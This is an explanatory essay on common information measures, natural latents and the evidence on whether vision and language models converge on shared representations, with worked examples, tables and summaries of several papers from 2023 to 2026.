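*Wyner's common information*, $C(X;Y)$, is the least information that a mediator can carry about the pair of signals. In Karakasis and Saad's example, two microphones record one speaker, each with its own background noise. The voice is a mediator because it explains all the dependence between the recordings, but it isn't redundant because neither recording determines it exactly.

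The three quantities always satisfy

$$K(X;Y) \le I(X;Y) \le C(X;Y).$$

Karakasis and Saad show that they are equal precisely when the Gács–Körner variable is also a mediator or, in Wentworth and Lorell's terms, when an exact natural latent exists.

### The table, with and without noise

With perfect sensors, the table satisfies this condition. When the camera's signal is "red cube", the probe's signal can be "warm cube" or "cold cube", but never a ball. The signals form two clusters, one for cubes and one for balls, so shape is the Gács–Körner variable and carries 1 bit. Each signal has 2 bits of entropy and the pair has 3 bits, so their mutual information is also 1 bit, and shape is an exact natural latent.

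Now suppose the probe misreads shape 10% of the time, at random. Any signal from the camera can then occur together with any signal from the probe. All the signals join into one cluster, and the common information falls from 1 bit to 0. To calculate the mutual information, let

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

be the entropy of an event with probability $p$. For a 10% error, $h(0.1)$ is about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. Shape is still a mediator, since the probe's errors are independent of everything the camera registers. But it is no longer redundant, because the probe's signal leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

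A different failure occurs if the probe is perfect again but colour and warmth are correlated, so that red objects are warm and blue objects cold 90% of the time. Shape is still redundant and the common information is still 1 bit, but shape no longer explains all the dependence between the signals. Colour and warmth still share 0.53 bits once the shape is known, which is the mediation error.

| Case | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner | Redundancy error of shape | Mediation error of shape |
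|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensors, independent features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe misreads shape 10% of the time | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Colour and warmth agree 90% of the time | 1 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 0 | 0.53 |

All figures are in bits. The Wyner values use Wyner's solution for a pair of bits that agree with a fixed probability, and Karakasis and Saad reproduce that solution. When the probe misreads shape, the mediator that carries the least information is a noisy bit, not the true shape, and it differs from each instrument's reading about 5% of the time.

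In the example where colour and warmth are correlated, two analysts could form different concepts from the same records. Alice might explain the dependence by shape and colour, and Bob by shape and warmth. Both explanations are complete, and nothing in the data favours either. Alice can recover shape exactly from Bob's latent, but if she guesses colour from warmth, she will be wrong 10% of the time. How much such an error matters depends on her utility function.

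### Noise and repeated readings

The drop from 1 bit to 0 does not depend on the size of the error. A probe that misread shape one time in a thousand would also have no common information with the camera, even though its signal would leave only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about shape. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014), another cryptography paper, contrasts Gács–Körner common information, which can jump after a tiny change in the probabilities, with Wyner's, which changes smoothly.

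Gács and Körner proved that comparing many objects doesn't recover the lost bit. Their quantity is the rate at which two parties can extract identical random bits from long sequences of paired signals. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) confirms that this rate is zero unless the signals split into separate clusters. The camera and the noisy probe could examine a million objects and still not agree, with near certainty, on even a small, fixed number of bits per object.

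If the probe touches an object three times and its errors are independent, the remaining uncertainty about shape falls from 0.47 to about 0.14 bits, and more touches reduce it further. But the common information stays at zero however many times the probe touches the object, because all of its readings could be wrong. So for real instruments, the size of the redundancy error is more informative than whether exact common information exists.

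The general bound is rather weak for large errors. For the probe that misreads shape 10% of the time, it allows twice 0.47, or 0.94 bits of uncertainty about a variable that has only 1 bit to begin with. A better bound is available because the camera reads shape perfectly. Let $Y$ be the probe's signal, $S$ the shape and $\Lambda$ any mediator. Since the camera's signal determines $S$, the probe's signal adds nothing about it for someone who knows $\Lambda$, so

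$$H(S \mid \Lambda) = H(S \mid \Lambda, Y) \le H(S \mid Y) \approx 0.47.$$

Bob reaches this limit if his latent is the probe's signal itself. Alice's concept of shape then translates into "what the probe reads as shape", which is right 90% of the time.

Information theorists have relaxed the exact definition in similar ways. Karakasis and Saad describe a version by Salamatian and colleagues in which the variable is a function of one signal and has at most $\delta$ bits of entropy given the other. This is nearly the same as Wentworth and Lorell's approximate redundancy. In another version, by Kleinman and colleagues, the variable can be random, as long as its probabilities are the same given either signal.

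Adding observers makes exact agreement harder. Suppose a third instrument on the original table registers colour and warmth but not shape. The camera and the probe share shape, the camera and the new instrument share colour, and the probe and the new instrument share warmth. Each pair has 1 bit in common, but all three together have none. A variable that explains all the dependence among them must include shape, colour and warmth, so it carries 3 bits. Karakasis and Saad show that, in general, adding signals can never increase Gács–Körner common information or decrease Wyner's.

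### When trained networks find what they share

The results so far assume that the observers know the exact probabilities. Real learners have only samples and must discover the shared variables themselves. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves that learners can discover these variables under certain conditions.

The data come from hidden variables $z_1, \dots, z_N$, which may affect one another. Each *view* $x_k$ depends on only some of these variables, through its own function $f_k$. Similarly, each medical test shows only part of a patient's condition. An X-ray shows a broken bone, an MRI scan shows damage to the tissue around it, and a blood test may reveal an infection.

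One network, or encoder, $g_k$ processes each view. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{k<k'} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_k(x_k) - g_{k'}(x_{k'}) \rVert \;-\; \sum_k H\big(g_k(x_k)\big).$$

The first term rewards encoders for giving the same output when they receive views of the same situation. On its own, it would allow a useless solution in which every encoder always outputs zero. The second term prevents this by rewarding outputs that spread out and so carry a lot of information. To score well on both, the encoders must drop whatever is private to one view and keep everything that all the views share. In practice, Yao and colleagues approximate this objective by contrastive learning, which brings the encodings of matching inputs together and pushes the others apart. (Contrastive learning also features in an argument that learners with different senses converge on one kernel, a table of the similarities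 between items.)

Yao and colleagues prove that at the minimum, each encoder's output is a smooth, invertible function of the shared variables and depends on nothing else. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each view is a smooth function of its hidden variables, with a smooth inverse and no noise. Someone who knew the function could recover all of that view's variables exactly.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and almost every combination of their values has positive probability density. So no hidden variable is an exact function of the others.
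- The learner receives the views together, with each set describing the same situation.
- The learner knows how many variables the views share.
- Training finds the true minimum, as if from unlimited data.

A second theorem does not require knowing the number of shared variables, and it needs only one encoder per view, even when different groups of views share different variables. The learner chooses which of each encoder's outputs to compare, and a penalty encourages it to share as many as possible. But Yao and colleagues note that this problem is hard to solve with a finite sample.

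The proof depends heavily on the assumption about noise, which is that every view determines its own hidden variables exactly. Each view then also determines the shared variables, so they are redundant by construction. A sensor with random errors doesn't satisfy this assumption. Neither does the gear instrument that mixes speed and temperature into one reading, because a single reading isn't enough to recover both.

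Mediation isn't necessary, however. If the private variables of two views are correlated, the encoders still recover the shared variables, even though these don't explain all the dependence between the views. In a continuous version of the table where colour and warmth are imperfectly correlated, the method would learn only shape, because encoders that used colour and warmth would sometimes disagree.

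The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner separates the variables it recovers. If two views share a gear's speed and temperature, the encoders may represent any invertible mixture of the two. Yao and colleagues prove that a learner that has recovered two blocks of variables can also isolate their overlap, so adding a third view that shares speed but not temperature with the others lets the learner isolate speed. This bears on whether abstractions come as a discrete set, because in this setting instruments that overlap in different ways can separate variables that similar instruments would leave mixed.

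Yao and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with six hidden variables and four views. When these variables were independent, the learned representations predicted the shared ones almost perfectly and the private ones hardly at all. They also trained encoders on sets of two images and a caption. A single training run recovered the variables shared by each combination of views about as well as two earlier methods that handle only two views. In that test, the researchers specified which variables were shared, a requirement they relaxed in a further experiment. The theory doesn't cover discrete variables, such as the caption's words, or the errors of finite samples, so only experiments support the method in those cases.

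The assumption about paired views is probably the hardest for real observers to meet. The training objective compares the encoders' outputs directly, so the networks learn to agree. The theorem shows that learners trained to agree can find exactly what they share, but not that a camera-based learner and a touch-based learner would reach the same variables if they trained separately. Yao and colleagues leave open the related problem of combining views collected at different times.

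### When different goals need the same information

Observers who receive the same signals may still keep different parts of them, because they have different uses for the information. The essay *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* (2023) is about when different utility functions favour the same summary.

In the basic model, an agent observes the state of its environment, writes one of a limited number of messages, and then chooses an action using only that message. The *information structure* is the rule that assigns messages to states, and it may involve chance. A rule that doesn't involve chance, such as that of a noiseless instrument, partitions the states by message.

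The statistician David Blackwell proved that one structure is at least as good as another for every utility function exactly when the second is a *garbling* of the first. This means that someone could produce the second's messages by processing the first's, possibly with added randomness. This ranking is called the *Blackwell order*. For partitions, the first ranks at least as high as the second exactly when it refines the second or is the same partition.

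The proof is easy for partitions. If $P$ refines $Q$, an agent with $P$ can merge its groups and do whatever an agent with $Q$ would do. If $P$ doesn't refine $Q$, some group of $P$ contains two states that $Q$ separates. Under a utility function that gives 1 for correctly naming the state's group in $Q$ and 0 for a wrong answer, the agent with $Q$ always gets 1, but the agent with $P$ can't tell those two states apart and must sometimes get 0.

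The Blackwell order leaves many pairs of structures unranked. The camera is better for betting on colour and the probe is better for betting on warmth, so neither is better for all purposes. A structure that is better for every goal must contain all the information in the other one, so having more bits isn't enough. Therefore, no partition can beat a different partition with the same number of groups for every utility function. If agents have room for only a few messages and their goals can be anything, they have no reason to converge.

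*Natural Abstraction* then adds structure to the world to find when agents agree. It first assumes that utility depends on the agent's action and only some features of the environment. Every agent can then ignore the other features without loss, and all agents agree on the smallest summary that is sufficient for every goal. If they have fewer messages than this summary needs, they again disagree about what to drop.

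Second, suppose that actions lead to outcomes in a shared world and that agents care only about those outcomes. One summary can then be best for everyone even when it leaves out useful information. The essay gives an example where the environment has two independent features, one with four values and the other with five. Each action names a target outcome and a value of one of these features, and produces that outcome only if the named value is correct. Actions that rely on the four-valued feature also fail 1% of the time.

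An agent with four messages does best to record the four-valued feature, which lets it reach any target 99% of the time. If it recorded the five-valued feature instead, it could identify at most four of the five values and would succeed about 80% of the time. An agent with five messages can record the five-valued feature perfectly and never fail. So every agent with four messages prefers a different summary from every agent with five, and the two summaries give no information about each other.

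This is a problem for the idea that a weaker agent's abstractions form a subset of a stronger agent's. In the example, one additional message makes the first summary obsolete. But the environment is artificial, and the additional message improves success only from 99% to 100%, so agents that had to economize on memory might all stop at four messages. Another example has a single best summary at four messages, disagreement from five to thirteen, and agreement again at fourteen. The essay suggests that abstractions of different sizes will usually be related, but finds no general reason why they must be.

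The essay also has a weaker result that covers most utility functions instead of all. It considers probability distributions over utility functions that treat certain outcomes as interchangeable. If one structure lets an agent achieve everything another does, up to swapping those outcomes, the first is at least as good on average. Some abstractions are therefore more widely useful than others, but this is far from showing that most agents settle on the same few.

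Different instruments add a further limit because, according to the essay, a sensor that loses information restricts which structures an agent can use. If the instruments are noiseless, an observer's possible summaries are its instrument's full partition and any partition formed by merging that partition's cells. Two observers can choose the same summary only if it is available to both, so any shared summary must be a function of the Gács–Körner variable. On the original table, shape is the only such summary that keeps any information.

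### Existence and representation

These theorems do not guarantee that a given pair of observers has a natural latent to share. For example, two flips of a coin of unknown bias have none. If every bias is equally likely, the flips match two-thirds of the time, so they are dependent. But their Gács–Körner common information is zero because every combination of heads and tails is possible. Two readings that follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.99 also have zero common information, even though they share about 2.8 bits of mutual information. Karakasis and Saad conclude that Gács–Körner common information is zero for most distributions of practical interest.

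Approximate natural latents are more common, but using them requires deciding how much error is acceptable. A latent whose error is small when measured in bits may still be wrong in a few rare cases, and those cases can matter a great deal under some utility functions.

Even where an exact natural latent exists, a learner may have no variable that corresponds to it. Wentworth and Lorell guarantee only that Bob's latent determines the natural latent. If Bob stores the camera's whole signal, his latent determines shape, but he may never have computed shape or used it. In a real network, the function that recovers shape could be very hard to find. The guarantee also requires Bob to have a mediator. If a network has discarded shape because its task is narrow, the theorems don't imply that its concepts can express shape.

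Wentworth and Lorell expect learners to converge on natural latents where these exist, but they haven't proved that trained systems do so. Their intuition is that a natural latent serves two purposes. A system that predicts one part of its data from another through a narrow channel benefits from passing on only the smallest mediator. A system with missing or unreliable inputs benefits from tracking information that is repeated across many of them.

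## The evidence from vision and language models

A network trained on photographs and one trained on text never receive the same input, and their representations share no coordinates. One might encode a photograph as 768 numbers and the other a sentence as 4,096, so researchers compare how each network relates items to one another. They collect pairs, such as photographs and their captions, and give each network its half of every pair. Then they calculate how similar the image network's vectors are for every two photographs, and do the same with the language network and the captions. This produces two tables with matching rows and columns, since photograph 7 and caption 7 belong to the same pair.

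Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measure similarity by the inner product of two vectors. If $f$ is the image network and $g$ the language network, the tables for photographs $x_i$ and captions $y_i$ are

$$K(i,j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle, \qquad L(i,j) = \langle g(y_i), g(y_j) \rangle.$$

Each table is a *kernel*. In *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace each item's vector with its row in such a table, which lists the item's distances to all the items. These rows have the same length in every network, so they are directly comparable.

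### Shared neighbours

The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* uses only the most similar items. For each item $i$, let $S_K(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to it in the first network and $S_L(i)$ the $k$ closest in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_K(i) \cap S_L(i)|}{k}.$$

In an invented example, an image network encodes five photographs and a language network encodes their captions, each as a single number. The image network puts the tennis ball near the lemon, which looks similar, and the language network puts it near the racket. With $k = 2$, each item's nearest neighbours are as follows.

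| Item | Image network | Language network | Nearest two, image | Nearest two, language | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0 | lemon, ball | lemon, ball | 1 |
| Lemon | 2 | 1 | ball, apple | apple, ball | 1 |
| Tennis ball | 3 | 6 | lemon, apple | racket, bat | 0 |
| Racket | 7 | 8 | bat, ball | bat, ball | 1 |
| Bat | 9 | 9 | racket, ball | racket, ball | 1 |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. With $k = 1$ it falls to 0.6, because the lemon's closest neighbour is the ball in one network and the apple in the other. With $k = 4$ it must be 1, because every item is then a neighbour of every other.

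Two networks that picked neighbours at random would still score $k/(n-1)$ on average. That is 0.5 here, where $k = 2$, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. In a large collection, the chance level is close to $k/n$, which is the figure *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses.

### Whole tables

Two other measures use every entry of the tables. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) as a way to compare networks. It first centres each kernel by subtracting averages, so that a constant added to every similarity makes no difference. It then multiplies the centred tables $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ entry by entry and scales the total:

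$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}^2 \;\sum_{i,j} \bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1. When each item has just one number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns, which is 0.86 in the example.

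*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with one another and with models. It lists the distance between every two items in each system and correlates the lists. The five items form ten pairs, and the correlation is 0.70. (The figures of 0.9 and 0.6 for the camera and the touch probe, and for the two cameras, were scores of this kind.)

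The same two networks score 0.6, 0.70, 0.8 or 0.86, depending on the measure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, distinguish measures that depend on the size of the distances, such as CKA, from those that depend only on their order, such as neighbour overlap. If the language network placed the ball, racket and bat at 60, 62 and 63 instead of 6, 8 and 9, every item would keep its neighbours, so neighbour overlap would stay at 0.8, but CKA would fall to 0.66.

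### The 2024 results

Huh and colleagues began their work in early 2023, when it was clear that larger networks trained on more data performed better, but not why (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different objectives, are converging on one statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the networks recover the things that cast them.

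Their first experiment compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places, using $k = 10$. They also tested each network on 19 classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the network reached at least 80% of the best result. Networks that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker ones differed from each other in many ways. All 78 take images as input, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of different sensors. The networks also differed in their training images, some of which were synthetic, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those differences from the effect of competence.

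The second experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions, again with $k = 10$. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes. Some had learned to name objects and some to fill in hidden parts of images. Others were DINOv2 models, which learn from images without labels, and CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions.

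A transformer has many layers, each with its own representation, and nobody knows in advance where two networks will agree. Huh and colleagues therefore scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score. They report three main findings:

- The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with language models.
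- CLIP models scored highest, as their training on captions would suggest. After further training to classify images, their agreement with language models dropped.
- Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 for random choices. Keeping only the best pair of layers also raises the score somewhat. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still unexplained. Among later studies, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) revises the baseline, and Koepke and colleagues use much larger collections and several captions per image.

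The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Huh and colleagues first used CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models with the same kind of input. They consider CKA too strict because it counts the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they restricted a version of CKA to each item's nearest neighbours, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. This is a reasonable defence of the neighbour score, but it narrows the finding. Bangachev and colleagues point out that the link between performance and similarity in the 2024 paper is limited to neighbour overlap.

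Huh and colleagues also cite evidence from *stitching*, in which researchers connect part of one network to part of another. Merullo and colleagues found that a language model could answer questions about pictures well when a single linear map connected a vision model to it. This shows that the language model can use distinctions the vision model encodes. But they had to train the map, so the result doesn't show that the two models' concepts could be matched without training.

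### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might converge. One is that networks now learn many tasks at once. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for all the tasks. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports this with a theoretical result about classifiers. It concludes that convergence can occur as long as the tasks together span the space of the underlying data.

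Huh and colleagues also argue that if one representation is best for a given objective, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, while small networks of different designs may each learn a different approximation. Finally, they argue that training tends to find simple solutions among the many that would fit a very large network to its data, and they expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

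These are hypotheses, and no experiment in the paper isolates any one of them. The capacity argument assumes that there is a single best representation, or at least that different objectives have similar best representations. The simplicity argument assumes that the same things are simple for different networks, which is more plausible for two transformers than for a transformer and an animal.

None of the three causes can supply information that an instrument doesn't record, but they could explain why two observers use the information they both have in the same way. Huh and colleagues accept a similar limit, expecting convergence only from systems that do well at many tasks, because a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little to share.

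### The kernel argument

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, set in an idealized world, for what the networks converge on. It concerns contrastive learners, which here learn to tell signals that occur close together from signals paired at random. The argument uses *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how often two signals occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

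$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

For example, if $a$ and $b$ each make up 10% of all signals, a random pair will be $(a,b)$ 1% of the time. If 4% of nearby pairs are $(a,b)$, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is 2 bits.

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each kind of data, such as images or text, records an event through a fixed function that gives a different signal for every different event. Anyone who knew the function could work out the event from the signal.
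2. The learner receives two signals and judges whether they occurred close together. If a fraction $q$ of its training pairs did, Bayes' rule gives the log odds of the best possible judgement:

$$\log \frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)\,P(b)} = \text{PMI}(a,b) + \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

3. The learner has to express this judgement as the inner product of two vectors. At the optimum, therefore, $\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \text{PMI}(a,b) + c$ for some constant $c$. Its kernel is the table of PMI values, shifted by a constant.
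4. The functions in step 1 only relabel events, so two images occur together exactly as often as the events they record, and so do the matching sentences. The PMI values are the same for images, text and events. Learners trained separately on images and on text therefore arrive at the same kernel, up to a constant.

Step 3 also requires that the PMI table, with a suitable constant added, can be written as inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that this is possible if the world is smooth enough, though they call their condition somewhat strict.

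The crucial assumption, made in step 1, is that no observation loses information. Suppose the cubes and balls pass by on a conveyor belt. Shapes and colours come in random order, but two adjacent objects are equally warm 80% of the time. For the touch probe, two signals have a PMI of $\log_2 1.6$, or about 0.68 bits, if their warmth is the same, and $\log_2 0.4$, or about −1.32 bits, if it differs. For the camera, every pair of signals has a PMI of zero, because nothing it registers follows a pattern. Both learners could therefore meet the argument's standard of perfection and still have different kernels.

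Huh and colleagues note that touch could convey the shapes in their illustration but not the colours, and they call this an important limitation. They suggest a weaker version of their hypothesis, in which the mutual information between two networks' inputs and the capacity of each network limit how closely their representations can agree. They have not proved this version, but they ran a preliminary test. They took images with very long captions, had a language model summarize the captions at several lengths, and compared the agreement between image and caption representations at each length. Longer captions gave higher agreement, as expected if missing information limits it.

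The theorem by Yao and colleagues allows each view to miss some of the hidden variables, but it requires the networks to train together on matched views. The argument by Huh and colleagues lets the networks train separately, but it requires every view to capture all the hidden variables. Neither result covers two observers who learn separately and whose instruments only partly overlap, which is the usual situation for observers with different senses.

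The argument also covers few of the models in the experiments. Most language models learn to predict the next word, and several of the vision models learned to classify or reconstruct images. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that such training also captures which things occur together, but their proof doesn't cover it. In addition, how often people write about an event doesn't always match how often it happens. They write more about accidents than about safe journeys, so the PMI values for text can differ from those for the world even if every sentence is accurate.

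One small experiment fits the theory well. Huh and colleagues sampled 300,000 pixel colours that occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs. They calculated the PMI of each pair of colours and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with a high PMI were close together. For language, they put 20 colour words into short sentences and arranged the words by the distances between their encodings in two language networks. After rotation and scaling, all the arrangements roughly matched a standard colour space designed to reflect human perception. A network can therefore learn from text alone that orange is closer to red than to blue, at least if people who can see wrote the text.

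### Matching images to words without pairs

The scores above rely on someone having paired the images with the captions. If the two networks organize the world alike, the pairs should be recoverable from the structure of each network alone. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested this in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*.

They worked with whole classes, such as cats or airplanes, instead of single images. For each class they averaged the image network's vectors over many photographs and the language network's vectors over several phrases containing the class name. They then calculated the distances between classes in each network and looked for the matching $\pi$ that made the two tables of distances as similar as possible:

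$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \big(d_{\text{image}}(i,j) - d_{\text{text}}(\pi(i),\pi(j))\big)^2.$$

The five-item example shows that this is a much harder test than neighbour overlap. Over the ten pairs of items, the correct matching has a total squared difference of 46. Swapping the apple with the bat and the lemon with the racket in one network reduces the total to 10. The correct matching is therefore not the best fit, even though the networks have a neighbour score of 0.8. Fruit and sports equipment form similar patterns, so distances alone don't reveal which is which.

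Ten classes can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. The table gives the average percentage of classes matched correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for three large image networks and two language networks. Random matching would average 10%.

| Image network | Learned from | With MPNet | With RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 20.5 | 47.0 |
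| DeiT | Images with class labels | 28.5 | 59.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 69.5 | 100.0 |

DINOv2 was trained without captions or labels, yet its distances between groups of photographs were enough to identify all ten classes by name. With the other language network, its score fell to 69.5%, and CLIP did worst here even though it had learned from captions. The search found the best-fitting matching in every case, so the low scores reflect real differences between the tables of distances.

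Schnaus and colleagues then used sets of up to 100 classes. Accuracy was high for small sets, especially those below 40 classes, and fell as they added more. They had used the correct pairing to select the classes whose distances already agreed best, so only the matching was done without it. Some errors on larger sets may come from the search, because their program could prove that it had found the best matching only up to about 40 classes. Schnaus and colleagues nevertheless conclude that vision and language models represent some classes differently.

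They also built a classifier that needs no labelled images. It sorts the photographs into ten groups by similarity, matches the groups to ten class names, and labels each photograph with its group's name. The best version labelled 51.1% of the photographs correctly. The setup made this considerably easier, since the classifier received only the ten correct class names and every photograph belonged to one of those classes.

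Schnaus and colleagues found little support for the idea that networks converge as they get larger. Across 32 image networks and 27 language networks, the larger ones did not clearly match better on the ten-class sets or have clearly higher neighbour scores. The type of training mattered more than size. They suggest that the trend Huh and colleagues found on Wikipedia images may not hold on every dataset.

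*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reports more accurate matching without pairs, on a much larger scale. Its method learns to translate the vectors of one network into those of another. For one pair of networks, the translated vector was closest to the correct text's vector 99% of the time, in batches of 8,192 texts. But the work is mainly about text encoders, networks that turn text into vectors. Two text encoders receive the same kind of signal, so their agreement is weak evidence on whether observers with different sensors learn the same abstractions.

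### People make both kinds of data

The main difficulty with all this evidence is that people produce both the photographs and the captions. A photographer decides what to photograph, centers it in the frame and chooses the light. A writer then describes the features readers are likely to care about. On Wikipedia, editors choose an image and write its caption to suit the same article. Two networks might therefore agree because both learned about the world, or because both learned which distinctions people make.

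Suppose someone calls red balls and blue cubes "toys" and all the other objects on a table "parts". They photograph the toys on a green cloth and the parts on a white one, and caption each picture "toy" or "part". An image network could learn to separate the pictures by background, and a language network could learn to separate the captions by their words. The two networks would group the objects almost identically, even though nothing in the objects makes that grouping natural. A third observer who touched the objects without seeing the pictures or captions would have no reason to group them that way.

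Captions also don't come from a separate instrument. People usually write them after looking at the scene or the photograph, so most of the information has already passed through human eyes. Huh and colleagues' diagram of their hypothesis shows text as derivable from the image. In the table example, comparing a vision model with a language model is more like comparing the camera with a person's notes on its pictures than comparing the camera with the probe. The colour experiment has the same weakness, because the language networks learned from writers who can see colours.

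Some agreement appears even without learning. Schnaus and colleagues measured agreement as they shuffled a growing share of image and caption pairs. It fell steadily for trained image networks, and also for networks with random weights and for raw pixel values, which both started from much lower scores. So photographs with similar captions have somewhat similar pixels. The researchers explain that images of related things often share colours, such as the green landscape behind farm animals. This could reflect where animals live, how people photograph them, or both, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

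Some of the agreement between the models may also come from similar choices by the people who build them. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often aim for systems that reason as humans do, and that certain designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. The vision and language models in their main experiment are all transformers.

The confound is less damaging for translation than for the hypothesis itself. Restating a human goal in a vision model's terms requires the model to have human distinctions, and it doesn't matter much whether the model found them in nature or in people's photographs. But if the agreement comes from the photographs, it gives no reason to expect the same distinctions in a system that learned from radar, touch, or images that nobody selected.

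## How fine the agreement between vision and language goes

A vision model and a language model might both separate cars from birds but differ in which cars they represent as most alike. *Coarse structure* separates broad categories, and *fine structure* orders the items within a category. Two studies from 2026 tested how much of this structure vision and language models share, starting from the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions that Huh and colleagues used in their 2024 experiment. Both concluded, for different reasons, that the experiment's evidence supports less convergence than Huh and colleagues claimed.

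### Why unrelated networks can score well

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two properties of networks that raise similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

One is width, the number of values in each vector. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so each item is similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to everything else. If this holds in both networks, their tables of similarities look alike, with large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. CKA counts this as agreement. For $n$ items with independent random vectors of widths $d_1$ and $d_2$, the expected score is roughly

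$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1}{n+d_1}\cdot\frac{d_2}{n+d_2}}.$$

With 1,024 items, random vectors of widths 768 and 4,096 would have a CKA score of about 0.59. This baseline is lower for vectors from real networks, which vary more in some directions than in others, but it still rises with width. Larger language models usually have wider vectors, so their CKA scores can rise with size for this reason alone. Neighbour overlap avoids the problem because its chance level depends only on $k$ and the number of items.

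The other property is depth, which matters when researchers keep only the best pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. A vision network with 12 layers and a language network with 32 make 384 pairs. If the scores of unrelated layers varied independently, the best of 384 would be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it grows with the number of layers. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, so the two effects often occur together.

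### A baseline from shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by comparing each score with the scores that the same two networks get when the pairs are wrong:

1. Calculate the score for the correct pairs, including any search for the best layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random one, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search. Use the same shuffled order in every layer.
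3. Do this a few hundred times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score $s$ so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

With invented thresholds of 0.60 for CKA and 0.02 for the neighbour score, a CKA of 0.70 falls to 0.25, while a neighbour score of 0.16 falls only to 0.14.

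Shuffling breaks the link between the two networks but leaves everything else about them unchanged, so the same procedure works for any measure of similarity. If the networks are unrelated, the calibrated score will be above zero at most 5% of the time. In simulations with random vectors, the calibrated scores stayed at zero however wide or deep the networks were.

### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues then calibrated the scores of 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

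| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Closeness of fit after rotating one set of vectors onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three measures, which use the whole layout of the items, lose much or all of their trend after calibration, while neighbour overlap keeps its trend. The paper concludes that global convergence largely disappears and local agreement remains. "Disappears" refers mainly to the trend, because all 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would explain on both kinds of measure. So calibration removes most of the evidence that the layouts of vision and language models become more alike as language models improve, but it doesn't show that the layouts are unrelated.

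The exact figures also depend on which models are in the sample. The RV coefficient's correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on a subset of 48 pairs, all with DINOv2 vision models. This coefficient is the same as CKA when the vectors are centred first, as they were here.

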